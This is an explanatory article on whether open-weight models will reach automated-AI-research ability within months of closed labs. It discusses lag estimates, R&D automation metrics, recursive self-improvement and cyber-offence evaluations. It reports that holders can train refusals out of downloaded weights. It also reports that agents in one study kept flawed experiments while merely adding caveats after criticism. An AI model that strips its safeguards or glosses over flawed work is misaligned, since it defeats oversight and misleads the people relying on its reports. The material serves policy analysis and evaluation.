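# Open-weight models reaching automated-research capability soon after closed labs

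## The scenario and the argument behind it

Some AI developers keep a model *closed*, running it on their own servers and letting customers use it there, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. So far the best open-weight models have followed closely behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, estimated the gap on prominent benchmarks at less than a year. The question is what happens if that pattern holds until models can do most of the work of AI research themselves.

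Suppose that in January a closed laboratory finishes a model that does most of its research. The model proposes experiments, writes the code, runs the tests and interprets the results, while a few people set priorities. Two or three rival laboratories are close behind. The chief executives, worried about how fast AI research could speed up, agree to delay the next generation until they have better ways of checking what such models do. In May a developer outside the agreement uploads a model of about the same ability to a public website. Within days university groups, start-ups, government agencies and hobbyists in dozens of countries have copies, and each can decide what research to do with them. The agreement still binds the laboratories that made it, but they are now only some of those able to do this research.

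### What a download contains

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input, such as a question or a file of code. The "120b" in gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, stands for its roughly 120 billion weights.

Training sets a model's numerical weights. The developer starts with random values, runs vast amounts of text and exercises through the program, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in whatever direction would have improved the output. For a leading model, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. During inference, the program combines a user's input with the finished weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights. A single answer costs almost nothing compared with training, but running thousands of copies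 day and night on research would be expensive.

Anyone who downloads the weights gets the product of the training without paying for it. They can run as many copies of the model as their own or rented hardware allows, and the developer has no account to suspend and no logs to read. They can also study the model's internals, fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own data, and share the altered version. The download does not include filters that run on the developer's servers. It does include refusals trained into the weights, but a holder can train them out again. Microsoft and NVIDIA say in joint guidance, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable".

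Most of the debate about these freedoms concerns what people might build with a model, or whom they might harm with it. People can also use a model capable of research to produce better models, whereas a free accounting program can't write its own next version.

Journalists and companies often call open-weight releases "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Open-source software is code that anyone can see, change and redistribute under a permissive licence. An open-source AI model would also include its training code and training data, and most developers who publish weights withhold both. Meta released its Llama models with inference code but no training code, and under a licence with restrictions. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that open weights let people with the right equipment run a model, while true open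 source lets them build a similar one. In the scenario, the weights alone are enough to put the model to work. The lack of training code and data still matters somewhat, because a holder who wants to train a successor from scratch starts further back than the developer did.

Licence terms do little to limit what people who have the weights can do with them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites the allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. The report concludes that technical access to the weights matters more for governance than legal restrictions on their use.

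### Why a release cannot be recalled

The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model altogether. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and deleting the original files does not delete the copies. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and that this is a real obstacle for casual users. More determined users can look for a copy that someone else has stored or uploaded again.

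Advocates of open release do not dispute that it cannot be undone. Thinking Machines Lab had just published two open-weight models of its own when it released *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which calls safe open-weight models public goods. The paper states outright that release is irreversible and therefore argues for staged releases, in which a developer moves towards openness as evidence on safety comes in.

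Released weights can become less important even though the files are permanent. A model that led the field in May may be ordinary a year later, and anyone who wants to run it on a large scale still needs chips and electricity, which governments and cloud companies can withhold. But nobody can restore the situation before the upload, when only a few organisations had the capability.

### The argument in five premises

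The worry about the scenario comes down to an argument of this form:

1. Open-weight models reach research capability within months of the closed ones.
2. Their developers still release them at this level.
3. Holders have the hardware to use them for research.
4. What happens then depends on thousands of separate decisions.
5. No one can reverse the release.

Therefore agreements among a few laboratories no longer settle the outcome.

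The conclusion does not imply that the outcome is good or bad. Someone who mainly fears that one company will end up with all the power could accept every step of the argument and be relieved. The laboratories would keep a good deal of influence, since they would still have their head start and most likely the larger share of the hardware, but they could no longer decide the matter among themselves.

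Premises 1, 3 and 5 concern facts: how long open-weight developers take to catch up, how much hardware the work needs, and whether anyone can pull back a published file. Premise 2 concerns a choice that a handful of companies, and the governments with authority over them, will make. Premise 4 concerns both the number of capable holders, which is a fact, and what each of them chooses to do. These choices can also change the facts. If a laboratory keeps its best model for internal use, outsiders can't train their own models on its outputs, a method called distillation, and this may lengthen the lag. A government that restricts chip sales changes who can run which models.

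The argument needs all five premises, and it fails differently depending on which one gives way.

If open-weight models lagged closed labs by five years rather than five months, the conclusion would come true later. The labs would have had time to agree on rules, build defences or move far ahead, and the open-weight model might be a minor tool by the time it was released.

If nobody released weights at this level, the decision would stay with the organisations able to train such a model, and an agreement that included all of them could hold. Continued release is the premise most open to deliberate change. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, one of the best-known open-weight developers, published a policy that makes public download of its future advanced models conditional on a risk assessment. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the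 requirements rise as a model approaches the most advanced technology available, and the company has not announced that it will close any particular model. The rule is therefore strictest at the level of ability that the scenario assumes. A short lag and continued release should not be treated as independent, because an open-weight developer has more reason to hesitate over a release as it nears the frontier. But the premise needs only one willing publisher. Theft could also spread the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and a thief might well keep them private.

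A shortage of hardware would leave most copies sitting idle. The people who mattered would then be the much smaller group with large data centres, and agreements could be made with them instead. But a holder does not have to own machines to run the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer a published model to its customers, and that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the bare cost of computing. Testing research ideas also takes computing power, to train and evaluate new models, and a cheap host for the finished model does not supply it. Whether premise 4 should refer to thousands of deciders or a few dozen depends on how much computing power a holder needs for both running the model and testing ideas.

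The premise about separate decisions could fail even if copies were widespread and hardware plentiful. Nearly all holders might respect the same norms, or the leading laboratories might by then be so far ahead that nothing done with a downloaded model could affect the outcome. In either case, a few actors would still determine the outcome even though the capability had spread widely.

The final premise is that no one can recall a released model. If someone could, governments could allow a release, watch how people used the model, and withdraw it if they found evidence of harm. This premise has the firmest support of the five, and almost all of the dispute is about the other four.

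The conclusion that a small group cannot decide could also be true without open weights. If a dozen closed laboratories reached research capability within months of each other and some refused to cooperate, an agreement among the rest would settle nothing. So refuting the argument about open weights would not show that a small group can decide.

### Where the question comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, was the first to examine the question thoroughly. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* circulated as a technical report (Bostrom 2016) before *Global Policy* published it in 2017. OpenAI had recently started with openness as part of its brand, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, had argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna 2016) found that researchers concerned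 with AI safety were as divided over openness as everyone else.

Bostrom reasoned that if every developer has the same algorithms and code, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front when the most advanced systems arrive. A leader in a close race cannot easily pause. He imagined a safety measure that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works. A team that spends those six months may lose its lead to a less careful rival. More rivals make it likelier that at least one will go ahead without the measure, and harder for all of them to coordinate. With the four-month lag in the scenario above, the careful laboratory would finish two months after the open-weight model came out.

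He also saw advantages in openness. It reduces the chance that a small group captures the benefits, and it brings in outside researchers, who may recognize an unsafe system more easily than insiders do. He still judged that closer competition would increase existential risk, though he called the whole analysis tentative. He noted that a project might begin open and close later, which would keep the early benefits and avoid the later harms. But a developer who can close at any time cannot credibly promise to share, and that promise was one of the main reasons for openness.

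Bostrom defined openness as the prompt publication of code, algorithms and scientific ideas. His definition does not mention trained weights. Publishing weights has a stronger equalising effect than the one he described, because a rival with only the code must still pay for training, whereas a rival with the weights benefits from the developer's computing power and data without paying for them. But the effect comes later, because the developer can publish weights only after training is done, and in the scenario the closed leader has by then had its own model for months.

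More recently, in 2025, Andrew Dickson complained that detailed forecasts leave all this out. His essay, whose title begins *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models*, uses *AI 2027* as its main example. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, of how AI that automates its own development could lead to superintelligence. Dickson found the words "open source" in it once, in an aside about activists. Assuming a one-year lag, he pointed out that abilities that terrify the fictional developers in February 2028 would be available to the general public by February 2029, which the story does not mention.

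Kokotajlo answered in the comments, and said more than once that he was not confident. He said a minor laboratory might release the equivalent of a February 2027 model during 2028, though he thought this far from guaranteed given the obvious risks. By then, he thought, the leaders would have an army of superintelligent systems at work in the economy and the military, able to detect and stop a terrorist group that used the older model. He was in effect rejecting premise 4 while granting most of the others. When Dickson asked for research showing that a model a year behind would be irrelevant, Kokotajlo referred him to the forecast of development speed behind *AI 2027*. He had no survey of opinion and would not have trusted one. His reason for leaving out open models therefore depends on that forecast, and he gives readers who expect slower progress no separate reason to ignore them.

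## What it means for a model to be able to do AI research

The scenario begins with a closed laboratory whose model does most of its research. Companies use phrases like this for very different levels of ability, and an open-weight model could reach one level long before another. Four grades cover most of what they mean:

1. *Coding.* The model writes most of the code. People decide what to write and check the result.
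2. *Assigned tasks.* The model carries out a well-defined piece of work that would take a skilled researcher a few days.
3. *Supervised projects.* The model takes a research question, chooses an approach, runs the experiments and draws conclusions. People set priorities and judge the outcome.
4. *Full automation.* The model builds its successor without people.

The laboratory in the scenario has reached the supervised-projects grade, while real laboratories have passed the coding grade. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That does not make research five times as fast, because coding is only part of the work. If coding took up half of a researcher's week and a model did it instantly, the week's work would still take half a week. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck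 at Anthropic.

### Assigned tasks: OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal, announced the previous autumn, of creating an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition matches the assigned-tasks grade almost exactly.

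OpenAI used its own records to measure how often coding agents, which are models that write and run code over many steps, succeeded at tasks staff gave them. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several of these difficulty levels. The figures leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which would make the rates too high if those tasks failed more often than the rest.

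More than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention, and these tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition. A system that needs such help can count as an intern in OpenAI's sense, but a person has to be available to provide it.

OpenAI also measured how much its staff use agents. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, they ran for less total time than people worked. An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to this figure as one that finds an improvement. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and the company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these numbers.

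### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

Later that month Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves.

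Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and none had reached level 5.

Epoch's scale rates tasks, many of them much smaller than a project, so a model that "leads" a task does not necessarily meet the supervised-projects grade. For example, a model leads a task if it notices a training run going wrong and repairs it after a one-line request. The 26% shows how much of the laboratory's work Claude can take on piece by piece, while someone still has to choose the pieces and put the results together.

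The 26% figure also depends heavily on how raters distinguish "leads" from "collaborates", the level below it. At least 64% of the work is rated "collaborates" ("more than 90%" minus 26%), so a slightly more generous reading of "leads" could raise the 26% a lot. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk.

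Both companies did their own measurements. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and asked for larger staff surveys with finer answer options. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted that conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research in key domains.

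### Whole projects: the two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something close to supervised projects. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so agents could not look up the findings. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data.

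For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, credit for renting GPUs, its own virtual machine and access to the open web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents managed all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. This surprised the study's collaborators. Before the runs, nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely failures had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

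The agents' first ideas resembled the authors'. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewing tools criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats to their claims but kept the flawed experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

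Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one project in OpenAI's own software, nearly all the same failures occurred, so they were probably not specific to Claude or the program that ran it. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. They also do not know how much of the work at leading laboratories is this open-ended. If laboratories advance mainly by raising scores that a computer can check, agents that cannot write a good conference paper could still speed up their progress considerably.

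### Automation and faster progress

Handing work to AI speeds up progress only if the remaining human work and the experiments do not hold it back. Anthropic had earlier found that AI had not produced a sustained twofold acceleration. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher estimate. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its central result was that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. He notes that six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at no less than 1.5 times.

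Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The estimate also draws on models that Anthropic has not released. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and that the pace otherwise stayed the same.

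A doubled pace could be a one-time gain, or it could feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what separates these cases. In their basic model, better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to the research effort, which finds still better algorithms. They describe each step by an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if

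return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort that produced it. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same ability. When the product of the three terms is above 1, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1% after one round of the loop. When the product is below 1, each round adds less than the last, and growth slows unless the laboratory keeps adding people or chips.

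Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reported gains among AI engineers suggest about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, and a 15% gain about four times. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

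METR's estimate does not contradict theirs. AI can speed up research while the loop stays below the threshold, particularly since labs have also been adding staff and chips. But METR's work is newer, and a larger contribution from AI would suggest that the 9% is now too low. The two sources are not fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR.

Even full automation would not guarantee that progress accelerates. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree. Progress could still slow in a laboratory with no human researchers if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if experiments run short of computing power.

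### Where open-weight models stand

There is no comparable open-weight result for the intern claim, the 26% or the two research projects. OpenAI and Anthropic studied their own staff, and Kirgis and colleagues ran only closed models as agents and plan to run more closed models in the follow-up. Their study used open-weight models as experimental material when the agent working on personas repeated its experiments on Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama 3.

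Open-weight models are close behind closed ones in general comparisons. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that the top closed model led the top open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026. It also reported that six of the top ten models on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes on models' answers, were closed. These votes are weak evidence of whether a model can run experiments for a week. Cunningham and colleagues say that the abilities that improve algorithms may advance separately from the broader ones that most users want. An open-weight model could therefore be near the top of a general ranking but further behind at research, or the reverse.

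Research-engineering tests measure the ability to do AI research more directly. Kirgis and colleagues describe several, including RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on seven machine-learning problems under time limits. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. PostTrainBench gives agents a fixed time to improve a small language model by further training. A program scores the results, so open-weight and closed models can take the same tests.

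A fair comparison would also have to give both models the same time, hardware and scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and run code). Scores announced by two developers, each using its own scaffold, do not meet this standard. Even in a fair comparison, equal scores may not show equal ability, because a test cannot distinguish between models that both score near its maximum. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce published results from the original code and data. Anthropic says that AI systems went from about 20% success on it in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later.

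Even a tie would only show equal performance on assigned tasks. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could do the engineering but failed at the research. CSET considers existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring automated research.

The company measurements are also limited because they reflect the organisation around the model, including its internal tools, its records and the experts who correct the model. Someone who downloads an equally good model gets none of these. The trial by Kirgis and colleagues is a better guide to what that person could do, because it used a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from any provider.

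### A tie on benchmarks and a gap over several days

An open-weight model could tie with the best closed model on all the usual tests but go wrong more often in work that lasts for days, because a small difference in reliability adds up over many steps. Suppose the closed model gets 99% of steps right, the open-weight model gets 98% right, and one bad step ruins the job. On a five-step test they succeed 95% and 90% of the time, which could pass for a tie. On a 100-step project they succeed 37% and 13% of the time.

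Mistakes do less damage in real projects, since an agent can notice them and go back. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied recovered well from machine crashes but badly from poor research decisions. When they gave up on a good idea too early, there was no crash to alert them to the mistake.

How much the gap matters depends on how mistakes are caught. If the holder wants faster training code, a program can time every attempt, so the holder can run many copies and keep the best result. In the example, the open-weight model can still do the research, but it uses more inference compute because it needs nearly three times as many attempts for each success.

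If people have to catch a model's mistakes, their time limits how many agents they can use. When a model needs help twice as often, the same researchers can supervise only half as many agents. A start-up might be able to rent enough hardware for hundreds of agents but have only five people who can tell when one is going wrong. The same weights would then support less research there than in a large laboratory with more experts.

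AI reviewers might take over some of this checking. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. But both papers were bad, so the trial could not show whether the reviewer would recognise a good one. If AI reviewers can recognise good papers, someone holding the weights could make up for an unreliable model with more attempts, even in open-ended research. If they cannot, the open-weight model in this example would match the closed one at coding and at tasks a program can check, but its holders would wait longer for supervised projects than the benchmark scores suggest.

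## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Imagine a graph with dates along the bottom and test scores up the side. One line traces the best closed model on each date, and a lower line traces the best open-weight model. The horizontal distance between them is the *lag*: how long ago a closed model first reached the score that the best open-weight model has now. The vertical distance is the *capability gap*, the difference in score on a single date. Roughly,

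capability gap = lag × speed at which closed models improve.

Open-weight models can be catching up with closed ones when the gap is measured in months, yet falling further behind when it is measured in points. For example, if closed models gain 10 points a year and open-weight models are six months behind, the gap is 5 points. If a few years later closed models gain 30 points a year and the lag has shrunk to four months, the gap is 10 points.

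Something similar happened between November 2025 and April 2026. The table uses scores and release dates from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and covers some open-weight models that led the field at release. Each lag runs from the day a closed model first passed the same score. The Kimi models come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai in Beijing.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Score | Best closed score | Gap (points) | Lag (days) |
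|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 | 34 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | 150.3 | 4.2 | 204 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 155.1 | 6.9 | 173 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 158.6 | 7.6 | 153 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | 162.5 | 10.5 | 210 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 144 |

From Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K2.6, the lag fell by 51 days while the gap nearly doubled. The last two rows show how quickly one release can change both numbers. (Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled the weights for 27 July, the date used here.)

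The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives both the release-day lag and the current one. He uses the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he counts the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score to the day its weights became public.

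When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and trailed closed models by 64 days. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it trailed by 93 days, with a score of 337 against 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, came out on 1 December with a score of 323. It trailed by 175 days at release and 177 days on 3 December.

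The first premise of the argument is about how soon outsiders get a given ability, which the release-day figure measures. An average over every day also includes the waits between releases, so it is usually longer.

### Four months or six?

The most widely cited average comes from Epoch AI, which found that the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed one from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of 3.5 months and 7 points. The 3.5-month estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the two results don't show that the lag has grown. The gap has sometimes disappeared. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

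The 2026 figures seem to contradict each other. Epoch reports a lag of four months, but the 8-point gap in scores suggests a longer one. The best closed score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 on Epoch's trend, or by about 15 on an earlier estimate. At those rates, a gain of 8 points takes between 6.4 and 6.9 months. Epoch also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

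Index scores are uncertain because they depend on which benchmark results happen to be available, so Epoch repeatedly draws random samples of those results and recalculates every score. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, even if it scores lower in all the others.

This rule could more than halve Kimi K2.6's lag. The 153 days in the table run from 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed the score Kimi K2.6 later reached. But Gemini 3 Pro was only two points better, and if Kimi K2.6 beat it in 5% of the recalculations, Epoch would treat them as level. The lag would then be 130 days, counted from 11 December, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro. If Kimi K2.6 also beat GPT-5.2 Pro in 5% of the recalculations, the lag would be 74 days.

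When Epoch calculates the lag, it counts an open-weight model as caught up if its score nearly ties the closed model's. When it calculates the capability gap, it subtracts the open-weight score from the closed score, so a near-tie that shortens the lag still adds to the gap. Epoch says the average lag would be six months if an open-weight model needed a strictly higher score to count as caught up. This difference in method explains most of the mismatch between the lag and the gap. The rest may come from applying a two-year trend to a five-month period, since closed models improve in jumps.

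Four months is therefore close to the shortest average lag that Epoch's data allow, and six months is nearer to a best guess.

### Longer tasks and cyberattacks

An index of many benchmarks mixes short questions with long tasks. METR measures performance on long tasks more directly. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours.

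Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026 edition) fitted trends to METR's results and found that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. On this fit, the length of tasks that closed models can complete half the time doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long as the best open-weight model can. When the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open-weight model can do tasks of about seven hours at the same success rate.

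Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source AI, also found that the horizons of open-weight models were doubling faster than those of closed models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Mozilla calls its work a simplified reproduction, which is a weak basis for that forecast, so its estimate of the current lag is more useful.

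Tests of hacking ability suggest that the lag depends on how long a model must keep working on a task. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. The paper used two sorts of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it at all four levels of difficulty.

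The second kind of test had models attack a simulated computer network from start to finish. One network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a five-month-old closed model on the narrow tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best closed model at hacking.

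AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job. The second explanation would worry anyone relying on an open-weight model for AI research. AISI says its results can't be used to infer other abilities. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

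AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of 6 to 10 months, so open-weight models had got closer by mid-2026. The gap may have stopped narrowing since then. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber ability, 6 to 7 months behind closed models. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the lag grew again.

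Official estimates of the general lag are broad enough to include nearly all these figures. The International AI Safety Report put the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used external data to put it at four to eight months, and said the gap had narrowed over two years.

### Practised tests and unfamiliar work

Developers can train a model on exercises that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score faster than its ability to do other work. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models' scores drop more than closed models' on private tests, and says it may therefore underestimate the lag.

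The clearest evidence comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) included two software engineering tests. SWE-bench Verified is a public test in which the model has to fix reported bugs in well-known programs. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, in which the model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language and hidden tests check the result.

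| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 points on the unpublished one. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

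Practice on public tests may not explain the whole difference. Rewriting an entire tool is a different job from fixing one fault, and GLM-5.2 might do worse at it even if no developer had seen either test. Either explanation would be a problem for someone who wants to use the model for research, because new research is unfamiliar and often long.

Poor hosting can also make open-weight models look worse than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often send their questions to outside hosting companies, and a host that runs a model badly lowers its score. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its set-up.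 Bad hosting is therefore unlikely to explain the PortBench scores.

Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It had found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That is twice Epoch's average for roughly the same period. The figures differ partly because Epoch's rule for ties is generous, and partly because Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model, scored higher than DeepSeek V4 on Epoch's index.

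### How the choice of index changes the answer

Raschka and Epoch sometimes give very different lags for the same model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the index Raschka used, but 144 days behind on Epoch's if near-ties don't count. DeepSeek-R1 shows the reverse, at 130 days on Raschka's index and 34 on Epoch's, so neither index consistently favours open-weight models. The indexes weigh abilities differently, and small differences in score can change which closed model a new release is compared with.

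The gap varies even more between individual tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). But Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work, according to Mozilla. On the usual Elo scale, a 92-point lead means that the stronger model wins about 63% of direct comparisons.

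Kimi K3 was well behind closed models at hacking. AISI and CAISI tested it together in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of a test in which models build attacks on the Chrome browser. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model overall was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He also observed that the lag was shorter than before but that "the months are denser now", so a shorter lag in time need not mean a smaller gap in capability.

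### New kinds of model

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that a single index can't measure every generation of models from 2023 to 2026, because people design each benchmark to distinguish between the models of its time and stop caring about it once most models do well. It divides the period into three eras, chooses benchmarks for each, and measures how long open-weight models took to catch up with the first leading closed model of that era.

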